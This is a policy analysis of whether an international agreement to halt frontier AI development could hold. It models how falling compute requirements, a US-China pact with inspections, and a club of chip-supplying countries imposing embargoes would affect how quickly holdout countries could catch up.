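The number of chips needed for a given capability, which this section has so far treated as fixed, falls as researchers find better training methods and better ways to choose data. In a recent example from Stanford HAI's AI Index, the open model OLMo 3.1 Think 32B gets results comparable to those of xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. The AI Index attributes this to careful pruning and curation of OLMo's data. Training compute also depends on how much text a model is trained on, so the compute used to train OLMo may not have been 90 times smaller. Grok 4 may also be much better at things those benchmarks don't measure.

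Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls threefold each year. This is close to the rate Anson Ho and colleagues found earlier for language models from 2012 to 2023, when the requirement halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. That range makes a large difference to a regime meant to last several years. The table starts from the 290,000 H100s needed today for a 100-day run of 10^27 FLOP.

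| How fast the requirement falls | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|
| Halves every 14 months | 88,000 chips | 27,000 chips |
| Falls threefold a year | 32,000 chips | 3,600 chips |
| Halves every 5 months | 10,000 chips | 370 chips |

If the requirement falls by a factor r each year, a holdout with n chips can match a run that now needs N chips after

t = ln(N/n) / ln(r) years.

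If the computing power needed falls threefold a year, one Gigafactory of 100,000 H100s would be large enough in about a year, and Jupiter in a little over two. A cluster of 290 chips would take more than six years. If Jupiter's owners could also expand it 2.5-fold a year, the rate at which the computing power of new chip sales has been growing according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, its wait would fall to about 15 months. These estimates cover only the hardware, and a team would still have to learn the better methods.

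The cost of matching a given model also falls over time. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that Grok 4 cost about $480 million to train. If that cost fell threefold each year, matching the model would cost about $53 million after two years and $6 million after four, which a large university could raise.

While the leaders are still racing, the falling hardware requirement for any fixed capability does not help most countries keep up. The largest data centre has been growing a little more than threefold a year, so the leaders' hardware grows about as fast as that requirement falls. A country with a fixed stock of chips falls further behind the frontier every year, even as it approaches where the frontier stood a few years earlier. The list of countries that could match the leaders is therefore growing slowly, if at all. But a restraint regime would freeze the frontier, and the list of countries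 that could reach it would then grow quickly.

The list could eventually be long. University of Oxford researchers counted 32 countries with data centres suited to advanced AI development, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. Some of the 32 may not have 3,600 H100s to spare, but a determined government could buy that many with a small part of its defence budget if someone would sell them.

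### Would progress slow once the leaders stopped?

These timetables may be too short, because a regime would shut down most of the clusters where the leading companies test new methods. Researchers often can't tell whether a method works at large scale without testing it on such a cluster.

If the leaders' large experiments account for half of the yearly improvement, measured in doublings, then without them the requirement would fall by a factor of about 1.7 a year instead of 3. The 290,000 chips would become 97,000 after two years and 32,000 after four, so every holdout would need twice as long. If the leaders account for nearly all the improvement, a regime with few members could last much longer. OLMo is some evidence that their share is below 100%, since its developers got their results largely by improving their data, which takes less hardware than training larger models.

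### Training across many sites

Scattered chips would be a smaller obstacle if developers could train one model across several sites. In ordinary training, all the chips exchange updates after every step. For a model with a trillion parameters, each stored in two bytes, one full exchange is about two terabytes, which would take nearly three minutes over a connection of 100 gigabits a second. If each step took ten seconds of computation, the chips would be idle about 94% of the time.

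The sites can instead each train their own copy of the model for, say, 500 steps before combining the results. Waiting then takes up only about 3% of the time. But the copies drift apart between exchanges, so the combined model may learn less from the same amount of computing.

Federated learning, in which separate computing centres train one model together while keeping their own data, works on this principle. Abecassis and colleagues cite a project between the French supercomputing agency GENCI and the University of Bristol as evidence that countries can already pool compute this way. They expect concentrated clusters to keep some advantage. The method would help a partnership of middle powers more than a single small country, because spreading the work doesn't reduce the total number of operations.

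Small hidden sites also become more useful as the compute needed for a given capability falls. The draft by Scher and colleagues allows at most 16 H100s at each site outside monitored facilities. At that limit, a 10^27 FLOP training run would now need about 18,000 sites, which nobody could plausibly keep secret. If the compute requirement fell threefold each year, training an equally capable model after four years would take about 225 sites.

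### If AI does the research

AI systems could also speed up the search for better methods. Abecassis and colleagues expect this to widen the gap between leaders and followers, because the leaders would have the best automated researchers and the most chips to run them on. That seems right as long as the leaders keep developing AI. After a halt, the leaders would no longer be moving ahead, but followers could still use whatever models the leaders had already released.

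Under Gan's formula, if AI assistance doubled the speed of the follower's own research, the catch-up time in his scenario would fall from twelve months to about eight. Tripling the speed would reduce it to a little over six. A regime's founders would therefore have to consider which models they had already made available to the rest of the world. If they had released the weights of systems that can do AI research, they could not take those weights back and would need more states to join sooner.

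## Would one country, or the United States and China together, be enough?

The United States leads, so it is the only country that could delay frontier AI development by stopping alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up around six months after an American halt. Gan also puts the follower six months behind, but in his model it needs twelve months to catch a leader that has stopped.

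The difference comes from copying, which slows down once the leader stops. Suppose the gap is 100 units and the follower's own research moves at a constant pace. At first the follower closes nearly 17 units a month, about 13 of them by copying. At that rate it would catch up in six months. But after six months it is still 31 units behind and closing only seven or eight a month. Because copying continues to slow, catching up takes another six months.

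How much a halt buys therefore depends on how much of the follower's progress comes from copying.

| Share of the follower's progress that comes from copying | Time to catch a halted leader six months ahead |
|---|---|
| None | 6 months |
| 58% | 9 months |
| 80% | 12 months |
| 94% | 18 months |

Nobody has measured this share for China. Gan worked backwards from the AI Futures Project's figure of twelve months to get a share of 81%, so his model explains how a halt could gain a year but is not independent evidence that it would. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, believes in the same mechanism. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarise, he argues that slowing the United States would slow China too, because Chinese progress largely builds on American progress.

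Given its supply of chips, China would probably catch up with a halted United States in less than a year. Gan's follower does only as much research of its own as 1.7% of the leader's compute would support, but China has acquired about a seventh as much AI compute as the United States since 2022. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so a seventh of the compute would give a little over a third of the speed. Interpolation between the cases he reports gives about eight months for such a follower to catch a halted leader. This figure is rough, since neither country uses all its chips for frontier research.

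The United States could also slow down without stopping. In Gan's model, a leader stays ahead as long as it advances at least as fast as the follower does through its own research. A leader at full speed spends half its compute on improving capabilities, but it would need less than 1% to stay ahead of the follower Gan models, and about 7% if the follower had a seventh of the leader's compute.

However, a leader can keep its lead and still face a high risk of catastrophe. In Gan's model, a leader moving at the slowest pace that keeps it ahead needs 47 months, and the follower draws level just as the leader finishes. The chance of a global catastrophe is then 72%, compared with 80% in an all-out race, and most of that risk comes from the follower. Some domestic safety rules make catastrophe more likely. A ceiling on monthly risk raises the chance to 97%, because it slows the leader late in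 development, when systems are most dangerous, and lets an unrestrained rival catch up.

### What China's restraint would add

These probabilities all start from the AI Futures Project's judgement that full-speed development by the leader alone carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. They are more useful for comparing policies than for estimating the danger. The comparison depends heavily on whether one country, after finishing safely, could protect everyone from a second, more careless developer.

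| Policy | Chance of catastrophe if the first to finish can protect everyone | Chance if it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries race | 80% | 99% |
| The leader alone pauses for 12 months | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |

If the first to finish can protect everyone, a year's pause by the United States alone does nearly as much good as a year's pause by both countries, which gives 27%. China's membership matters because it allows a pause of two or three years, while the United States alone would lose its lead if it stopped for more than twelve months.

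If the first country to finish developing AI cannot protect any other, restraint by one country achieves very little. Even a two-year pause by both countries leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe, because Gan assumes that the follower learns about safety only half as fast as the leader and eventually completes its own development. A pact would then have to ensure that both countries develop AI safely, as well as make them wait.

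### A council of two

Scher and colleagues expect a pact between the United States and China to last longer than a halt by the United States alone, but not indefinitely. Without global enforcement, they write, the next closest actor would undo it, "likely in a couple of years". They add that nobody knows how far the current frontier is from superintelligence, so an outsider that reached the frontier might still need time to build it.

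Scher and colleagues think that the United States and China would not be enough if they only followed the rules themselves. But they also believe that a coalition led by the two, if it were worried enough about superintelligence, could bring other potential developers into the agreement or suppress their work, so two determined founders would probably be enough. The founders would have a couple of years to bring everyone else under the rules.

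That condition is demanding because the United States and China would have to care enough about the danger to spend money and lose goodwill getting others to comply. A government might agree to pause because it wanted a break from an expensive race, and still be unwilling to threaten a friendly country over a data centre.

The two founders would also control MIRI's agreement through its Executive Council. Scher and colleagues want few states to have a say over changes so that the council can respond quickly. The council could later admit other powerful states, or states with particular leverage over AI development, presumably including some that make chips or chipmaking machines. The draft also supports each founder's own intelligence gathering, so that neither has to rely on assurances from the other or from an inspectorate that no secret project exists.

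Having only two sides makes it easier to build hardware that both can trust. *Part III* of a series on hardware-enabled guarantees (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) examines devices attached to AI chips that could prove how the chips have been used or block forbidden uses. If two blocs distrust each other, each can supply its own security processor, and the device can lock itself whenever the two processors disagree. Countries outside both blocs could trust the device too, unless the blocs colluded. With three blocs, if chips stop working unless a majority regularly renews their permission to run, any two blocs can withhold renewal and make demands of the third.

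Under Plan A, each government would regulate its own companies, and everyone could check what the others were doing. The United States and China would strike their deal in 2029, pause in 2035 and resume in 2040. Astral Codex Ten describes the countries that join later as observers who don't really vote. They would follow the rules in return for data centres on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth these produce.

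MIRI's draft would restrict research so that nobody learns how to build more capable systems, while Plan A would publish it. In his full interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo says the public would see every step of how companies train their most powerful systems, including how they align them. He hopes this will speed up safety research and let companies in many countries catch up, so that no single company or government dominates.

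Publication would also help countries that hadn't joined by increasing, in Gan's terms, the amount that outsiders can copy. Copying would take them only as far as the shared ceiling, but any outsider with enough chips could then go further alone. So Plan A would probably need its later members to join sooner than a secretive pact would, unless the two founders' control of the chip supply keeps outsiders from getting enough chips.

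### Why would either country sign?

The usual argument that China would accept a shared limit on AI is that it is behind. Astral Codex Ten suggests that such a limit would amount to an enforced tie, which is better for the trailing country than losing. The same reasoning gives the United States a motive to refuse, because it is ahead.

Aarne and Petrie offer a simple test for whether a leader would join. Give an equal, cooperative outcome a value of 1. Let U be the value of winning the race, p the chance that a race ends in catastrophe for everyone, and q the country's chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. Losing counts as 0, the same as catastrophe. A country does better by joining if

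U × (1 − p) × q < 1.

They suggest that winning is plausibly worth at most 1.5 times an equal share, and that a race plausibly carries at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. At exactly those values, a country joins if its chance of winning is below 74%. A leader with an 80% chance would narrowly prefer to stay out, because racing is worth 1.08 times an equal share to it. It would join if the chance of catastrophe were above about 17%, or if the country behind offered it terms worth 8% more than an equal share.

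The result depends heavily on how much a government wants to win. If winning is worth twice as much as sharing, the leader with an 80% chance of winning joins only if it puts the risk of catastrophe above 37.5%. Aarne and Petrie also acknowledge that most states would rather lose to a human rival than be destroyed by AI. Accounting for that preference would make racing more attractive. Still, in this model a country with a large lead may join an agreement if its government takes the danger seriously. If winning is worth 1.5 times as much as sharing, even a country certain to win the race would join if it put the risk of catastrophe above one in three.

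China's interest in a deal is less certain than the usual argument implies. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, puts the American lead in AI at about eight months and notes that China is ahead in electricity, batteries, industrial robots and much else. Its author doubts that a rising, confident power would accept one of the most invasive agreements in history to avoid a defeat it doesn't expect. One of Plan A's authors replied that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal, because the side falling behind usually does.

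The reply works if both governments agree about who is falling behind. But each might believe it has an 80% chance of winning, which can't be true of both. With Aarne and Petrie's values and a 10% chance of catastrophe, both would then stay out, even though accurate estimates would lead at least one of them to negotiate. Sharing information about each other's progress might therefore help secure a pact more than further argument about its terms.

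### How long could they hold each other to it?

Once they have signed, each country must trust that the other isn't cheating. Gan models this as a game in which both have agreed to pause work on capabilities while continuing safety research, and each chooses whether to advance in secret. In his made-up values, survival is worth 1 to each country, and control over the future is worth another 4, split equally if both pause or both advance. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if neither advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

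| What happens | Value to the country |
|---|---|
| It advances secretly and the other never responds | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It pauses while the other advances | 0.6 |

Without inspections, each country does better by advancing whatever the other does, so both race and each gets 1.0. If inspectors find a secret programme in time, the other country restarts its own and both fall back to 1.0, but if they don't, the cheat gets 3.2. Complying is worth 2.5, so cheating becomes the worse choice once inspectors have a 32% chance of finding the programme in time.

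"In time" means within the response window. For cheating by the follower, this is its catch-up time minus however long the leader needs to restart. If inspectors would find a secret programme at an average rate of m per month, their chance of finding it within a window of w months is

1 − e^(−mw).

To reach 32%, m × w has to be at least 0.383. A window half as long therefore needs twice as much monitoring.

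The burden of monitoring also can't exceed the gain from cooperating. Each country gains 1.5 by cooperating (2.5 instead of 1.0) and loses 27 × m to inspections, so neither will accept a rate above 1.5/27, or one finding every 18 months. At that rate, the window must be at least 0.383 × 18, or about 6.9 months.

The pact starts with a comfortable margin because the window is twelve months. But compute doubles every six months during the pause, so a secret programme that begins two years in has 16 times as much compute as one that begins on the first day. After 18.9 months of pause, the follower's catch-up time has fallen to 6.9 months. From then on, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than the pact is worth, and both countries would rather race.

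Gan varies the assumptions to see what moves this date.

| Assumption | Last month in which cooperation pays |
|---|---|
| Original example | 18.9 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | never |

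Matched safety research helps because it makes cooperation safer, and therefore more valuable, without changing what a cheat would gain. The figure of 31.8 months marks when the game stops applying, not when the pact fails. Gan's pause is meant to last 36 months, and by month 31.8 the time left is no longer than the follower needs to catch up, so a secret programme could not overtake the leader before the scheduled restart.

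With equal compute, the follower would catch up in 4.4 months, which is too soon for a pact to begin unless monitoring became cheaper. At half the monitoring cost, a pact could begin if catching up took at least about 3.5 months. A follower with a seventh of the leader's compute falls between these cases. Interpolating again suggests that cooperation would be worthwhile for roughly the first four months at the original monitoring cost. A lasting pact between the United States and China may therefore depend on cheap verification even more than Gan's main example suggests.

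### What the game leaves out

A pact can pass Gan's test, which is about incentives, and still leave both countries badly exposed. At the minimum level of monitoring, a secret advance succeeds 68% of the time. Even if both countries paid the most they were willing to, inspectors would have only about a 49% chance of finding a cheat within the first twelve-month window. A government that thought a single successful secret advance would be fatal would want a much better chance of detecting it.

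The game also assumes that the leader loses decisively once the follower passes the frozen frontier. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day passes it, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the end of the model first. This kind of cheating would gain the follower much less if only the final arrival counted. But Gan also assumes that the follower always has twelve months to respond to cheating by the leader. If that window shrinks as well, the last month for cooperation can move from 18.9 to 12.4.

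The threat to restart has to be believable, and it may not be if a country is too afraid of a race. In the original example, a country that catches the other cheating would rather race than wait. Gan then tries the much higher risks from his simulations, with an 80% chance of catastrophe in a race. At first the leader would rather keep waiting than join such a race, so its threat doesn't deter cheating. After about six months of safety research, the risk has fallen enough for the threat to work, and cooperation is worthwhile only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

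A pact between two frightened governments may therefore need a punishment other than racing. MIRI's draft would let them disrupt a forbidden project directly. Plan A would let each country destroy the data centres the other had built since the deal. One method is a remote kill switch. Rodriguez and Cox describe another, in which each country builds its new data centres in a third country. If American data centres were in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, for example, either side could destroy the other's new chips without attacking its homeland.

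This would also slow Gan's clock, which runs only because compute keeps growing. If a breakdown of the pact returned both countries to their original stock of chips, cheating late would have little advantage over cheating early. But this works only for chips whose location the other side knows. It also brings host countries into a two-country pact, since Mongolia and Canada would have to accept foreign data centres that a great power might blow up.

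Gan's model includes only two countries, which is its largest omission for the question of how many participants a regime needs. Going by MIRI's estimate, a third might arrive after about two years. In Gan's original example, the pact stops being worthwhile before then, at month 18.9, so distrust between the members would end it before an outsider did. With cheaper monitoring, the outsider would arrive first.

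A third country could also weaken the pact before catching up. Suppose its programme raises the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 15% while the other two pause, but the other risks stay the same because a race between the two would finish before the third country mattered. Cooperation is then worth 2.35 to each member instead of 2.5. Under Gan's formulas, the shortest acceptable window rises from 6.9 to 9.8 months, and cooperation is worthwhile for only about the first eight months. If the third country raised the risk to more than about 18%, the pact could not begin. Two countries that expected an outsider to keep developing AI might therefore refuse to restrain themselves, even if they trusted each other fairly well.

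### Plan A's critics and its authors' odds

The strongest objection in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* is that Plan A specifies how the two countries could hurt each other but not how they would settle a disagreement. In one episode of the scenario, set in 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning while people use it. American regulators want to ban this, but Chinese regulators don't. The two presidents bargain, threaten and shout at each other until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban that binds both sides. The paper asks why either government would put its economy at the mercy of its main rival without knowing what rules apply before one country acts to hurt the other.

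A country might also destroy everyone's AI chips for reasons unrelated to AI safety. If China depended less on the chips than the United States did, losing them could leave China relatively stronger. Nuclear deterrence relies on radar that can show when missiles are in the air, but there would be no comparable signal of a dangerous advance in AI, and experts would disagree about what a training run meant.

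One of Plan A's authors answered that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better design. He added that even muddling through, with open research and the threat of destroying chips, would improve on the present race. That may be true, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because governments have to prefer the deal to the race before they sign it. Having only two members makes the problem harder, because neither can outvote the other and every dispute is a deadlock until one gives way. The critic doubts that either would give other countries the deciding vote.

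Some safety-minded commenters on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A objected that the plan restrains too little, because it leaves researchers free to share ideas and someone might discover a way to build superintelligence on modest hardware. Others replied that the plan does try to slow such discoveries, and one estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale compute. Another commenter pointed out that keeping an extremely efficient method secret would not protect a two-country pact, because if the American and Chinese governments both knew the method, each could use it without the other finding out.

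Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argues that a scenario meant to test a policy cannot simply assume the political change the policy requires. Plan A assumes a wise American government, although its authors tried to portray China's behavior realistically. They present the plan as a recommendation rather than a forecast. Rodriguez and Cox report that the authors put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5% to 20%. Friedman reports individual estimates of 3% to 15%, and about a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years.

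If these figures can be combined, they imply a 2% to 10% chance of a working ten-year agreement. Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments carry out Plan A. He recommends the plan because he thinks the alternatives are worse.

### From a dialogue to a pact

The United States and China are at a much earlier stage. Scher and colleagues propose reaching their full agreement in steps, starting with confidence-building and transparency measures. The Super Intelligence Dialogue that the two governments agreed to in September 2026 could produce some of those measures.

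Kokotajlo expects a working pact to resemble the cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union during the Second World War more than a signed treaty. Hundreds of officials on each side would be in constant contact, although the two governments would still spy on each other. If he is right, regular meetings between experts may matter more than an early declaration.

Kokotajlo has also changed his mind about the order of events. In Lawfare's *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2040*, recorded in August 2026, he regretted that almost nothing important happens in the scenario until the deal with China. He now thinks the United States should first adopt serious rules at home, for which there is already public demand, and then invite China to match them. American opponents of regulation usually argue that the country cannot restrain its companies until China restrains its own. Kokotajlo was encouraged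 that about a thousand employees of AI companies had petitioned for governments to have the power to slow development and coordinate the slowdown internationally, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had responded favourably.

If the United States halted frontier development while it negotiated, estimates by Scher and colleagues and by Gan imply that it would have six months to a year to get China's agreement before losing its lead.

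## Could a club of countries that control advanced chips be enough?

A pact between the United States and China would hold only until another country caught up, and catching up requires advanced chips. A club of countries that control those chips could slow that country by refusing to supply it, even without its agreement. The members would still have to restrain themselves, since they hold most of the world's AI chips.

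### Who could refuse to sell what

An AI chip combines a processor with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supply data fast enough to keep the processor working. Factories print the processors on silicon wafers with lithography machines, the most advanced of which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. A packaging plant then joins the processor and memory on a thin layer of wiring.

Most of these stages involve only a few companies. The table draws on Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) and on the notes to a draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book by two MIRI researchers. The last row follows Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), which lists what the American technology industry buys from Japan, South Korea and Europe.

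| Stage | Main suppliers | States that could deny it |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia designs the vast majority; AMD, Google and Amazon follow | United States |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML is the only maker | Netherlands |
| Advanced processors | TSMC makes about 90% | Taiwan |
| Packaging | TSMC | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | South Korea and the United States |
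| Wafers, materials and other equipment | Japanese, South Korean and European firms | Japan, together with the others |

A club could cut off memory and packaging without much harm to other industries, because AI chips use nearly all of both. Most advanced processors, however, go into phones, computers and networking equipment. The four leading American designers used only about 11% of the world's advanced processor capacity for AI chips in 2024 and 2025.

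A memory maker would also lose little at the moment by refusing a customer. Epoch AI reports that all three suppliers have effectively sold out and expects the shortage to last through 2027, so another buyer would take any memory denied to a holdout. The scarcest input changes over time, however. It was packaging in late 2024, and it may be advanced processors next.

### One state, two states or five

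To get advanced chips, a holdout country needs access to every stage of the supply chain, so the club has to block only one. But this works only if every supplier at that stage refuses to sell to the holdout.

The Netherlands alone could cut off the supply of new advanced lithography machines. That would stop a holdout from building its own advanced factories, but not from buying chips made on machines that ASML has already delivered. South Korea and the United States could have a faster effect by jointly withholding high-bandwidth memory. This could stop nearly all new AI chips from reaching any country except China, which makes some of its own memory. The smallest club that could cut off current supply to most of the world therefore has two members.

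A club of two would be fragile, because buyers look for substitutes. For example, half of the AI chips that Huawei, China's leading designer, will produce in 2026 use slower, more ordinary memory. A country that TSMC turned away might go to Samsung, which also makes advanced processors, and a country without access to Nvidia's designs might commission other designs. A club that restricted access at several stages of chip production would make each substitute less useful.

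The United States can also forbid some sales by foreign companies, since its rules cover certain chipmaking equipment built abroad with American technology, but it has still sought partners. In October 2022, it restricted China's ability to buy and make high-end chips (*The United States Announces Export Controls*). Rasser (2023) told a congressional commission that by April 2023 American officials had persuaded the Dutch and Japanese governments to adopt controls on chipmaking equipment as well.

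*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) lists five places where the key chip supply chain companies are concentrated: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield notes that many stages of the supply chain have only one to three companies, while each nuclear good under international export controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

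With five members, the club could also survive a defection, because the others could still block the supply chain at another stage. If South Korea resumed selling memory to a holdout, the holdout would still need someone to make the processors. In this respect, denying chips is easier than restraining AI development, where one unrestrained developer of superintelligence could undo everyone else's restraint.

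### If China stays outside

China is the only country outside these five with a substantial AI chip industry. Epoch AI's median estimates for 2026 are that Huawei will produce about 1.5 million AI chips and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei's best chip has about half the arithmetic speed of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022, so Huawei's output, measured in computing power, is less than 4% of Nvidia's.

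The last column of the next table shows how many training runs of 10^27 FLOP a year's chip output could support at once, if each run used 290,000 H100-equivalents for 100 days. The column overstates Huawei's capacity because Huawei's software uses its chips less efficiently.

| Huawei's output | H100-equivalents | Compared with Nvidia | Simultaneous runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, with all sources of memory | 880,000 | under 4% | 3 |
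| 2026, with Chinese high-bandwidth memory only | about 120,000 | about 0.5% | fewer than 1 |
| 2028, with Chinese high-bandwidth memory only | about 1 million | about 1% | 3 |
| 2030, on optimistic assumptions | 12–18 million | 12–18% of Nvidia's 2028 output | 41–62 |

Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 2026 chips will contain Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Another 510,000 or so will depend on foreign memory that Chinese firms stockpiled or smuggled, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. The remaining 750,000 will use a slower kind of memory.

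Memory will probably become a weaker chokepoint as Chinese production grows. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia could obtain 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Chinese suppliers provide to Huawei in 2026, but only 11 times as much in 2028. Lithography would then matter more. Without EUV machines, Huawei's manufacturing partner SMIC will be limited to the transistor density of a 5-nanometre process until at least the end of the decade, and China probably won't have advanced machines of its own until after 2030. Nvidia's advantage in computing power per unit of memory therefore grows from about 3-fold to 9-fold by 2028. A club would lose much of its leverage if it relied on South Korean and American memory alone, but would keep more if it included the Netherlands.

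A club without China could therefore slow Chinese development for years but not stop it. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2. The growth of the largest sites suggests that Colossus 2 has 1.8 million H100-equivalents, which would give Horinger about 126,000. With that many, Horinger could complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP in under eight months, if the software worked well.

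So far, Chinese chips have often failed to replace Western ones for training AI models. DeepSeek couldn't complete a training run for its R2 model on Huawei's chips, even with help from Huawei's engineers, so it went back to Nvidia's. But Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips are beginning to power training runs. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* concludes that Chinese developers could train on weaker domestic chips, at a higher cost, when they can't get Western ones.

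If the five chip-producing countries halted frontier development and China didn't, China would catch up in about eight months in Gan's model. With as much compute as the United States, it would take 4.4 months, so the chip shortage would delay China by three or four months at this stage.

A complete embargo that began on the day of the halt would add less than another month, because China could use the chips it already has. Epoch AI's estimates imply that China had about two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Even if foreign sales let that stock grow 2.5-fold a year, Gan's formula would give a little over seven months, compared with eight under the embargo.

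The shortage would matter more after China caught up, because its own research would advance only a little over a third as fast as the leader's had. If American companies were two years from superintelligence when they stopped, China would need roughly five years to reach it from the same point. This crude estimate ignores growth in Huawei's output and any help from AI researchers, but it suggests that a club without China could gain years if superintelligence is still some way off and only months if it is close.

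China could also retaliate. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that China cut off rare earth minerals and magnets to the United States, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Washington had to resume Nvidia sales to restart those shipments. McGuire reports in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that in December 2025 the Trump administration announced plans to approve sales of Nvidia's H200, the most powerful AI chip it had yet cleared for China. A chip club cannot work against China if the United States, its most important member, keeps making exceptions.

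China might eventually supply other holdouts as well. It has few chips to spare while its own developers are short of them, but it could have enough to export if it made 12 million H100-equivalents a year.

### If China joins

If China joined as a sixth member, no country outside the club could make large numbers of frontier AI chips by itself. Members would no longer have to worry about China selling to holdouts or embargoing rare earths.

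China would gain a secure supply of chips, which it may need more than the United States does. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. But Beijing objects to such clubs when others run them. *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, repeats the foreign ministry's position that AI belongs to all humanity and that countries should not form exclusive blocs. A club that included China and admitted any country willing to accept the same limits would answer part of that objection.

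Taiwan's status is another difficulty. China doesn't recognise Taiwan as a state, so Taiwan would have to join in some other capacity, as it did with the World Trade Organization, or comply without signing.

A club of six would still leave out Britain, France, India, the United Arab Emirates and many other countries that already have AI chips.

### The chips that holdouts already own

Refusing to sell chips stops the flow of new ones but leaves the existing stock in place. Suppose a holdout has 100,000 H100s when the club stops supplying it. Each year, a fifth of its remaining chips fail, while better training methods triple what each working chip can achieve. The holdout's effective compute, the number of working chips multiplied by their efficiency, then grows by a factor of 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 a year.

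| Years after supply stops | Working chips | Effective compute, in today's H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 80,000 | 240,000 |
| 2 | 64,000 | 576,000 |
| 3 | 51,000 | 1.4 million |
| 4 | 41,000 | 3.3 million |

After about 15 months, the holdout could complete the equivalent of today's 100-day run of 10^27 FLOP. Without the embargo, it could have expanded its chip stock 2.5-fold a year and finished in about six months. The embargo would delay the run by about nine months but not prevent it. Effective compute would stop growing only if two-thirds of the chips failed every year or efficiency improved by no more than 25% a year.

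Belfield argues that advanced chips are hard to stockpile because new generations make them obsolete within a few years or even months. That is true in a race, where a company needs the latest chips to keep up. But if the leaders stop, older chips remain good enough to catch up with them.

Holdouts may also stockpile components before the club acts. Chinese firms bought more than ten million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before American controls took effect in December 2024. Epoch AI considers that enough for one to two million Huawei chips. Samsung shipped an estimated seven million stacks to Chinese customers that December. Governments that spent a year negotiating a chip club in public would give potential holdouts similar warning.

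An embargo might still work, mainly because efficiency would probably improve more slowly once the leaders' large clusters shut down, and a holdout short of chips couldn't run many experiments of its own. The next table shows how much that slowdown would matter to the same holdout, measuring progress in doublings of efficiency.

| Share of today's efficiency progress that continues | Yearly change in effective compute | Time until the holdout can complete the run |
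|---|---|---|
| All | × 2.4 | 15 months |
| Half | × 1.4 | 3.3 years |
| A fifth | × 1.0 | never |
| A tenth | × 0.9 | never |

A commenter on Plan A attributed about 90% of algorithmic progress to large-scale compute. If that is right, the embargo could be enough by itself, because the holdout's chips would fail faster than its methods improved. If half of the progress continued under the embargo, the club would gain a few years.

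A shortage of chips can also encourage efficiency. SemiAnalysis describes how Chinese companies adapted by handling more requests at once and splitting the work of answering them between machines. Those techniques reduce the cost of running models rather than training them, so they are weak evidence about how quickly a holdout could reach the frontier.

If researchers in member countries keep publishing better methods, a holdout can use them without having to discover them itself. So a chip club has to restrict research or gain some control over installed chips, unless a halt cuts efficiency progress by at least four-fifths. Plan A would publish its research, so it would depend more heavily on controlling the chips.

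### A Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement would use access to chips as a reward for accepting oversight. An international AI agency would set safety rules and check whether countries follow them. Members would refuse to export large quantities of advanced chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant, and would resume sales if that country came into compliance. Belfield takes the idea from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that don't accept inspections face restrictions on nuclear imports.

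The agreement would develop in four phases:

1. Each advanced chip gets an identification number, and companies report transfers to a registry. Belfield thinks reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough to start one.
2. Auditors check the registry at random, and the last recorded owner is responsible for any chip that goes missing.
3. Manufacturers build security features into the chips.
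4. Members withhold chips from countries that stay outside the international agency.

The security features could solve part of the problem of installed chips. If chips needed regularly renewed permission to run, members could shut down a holdout's existing stock by refusing to renew that permission. This would work only on chips made with the feature, so the tens of millions of H100-equivalents that companies have already installed would need other controls.

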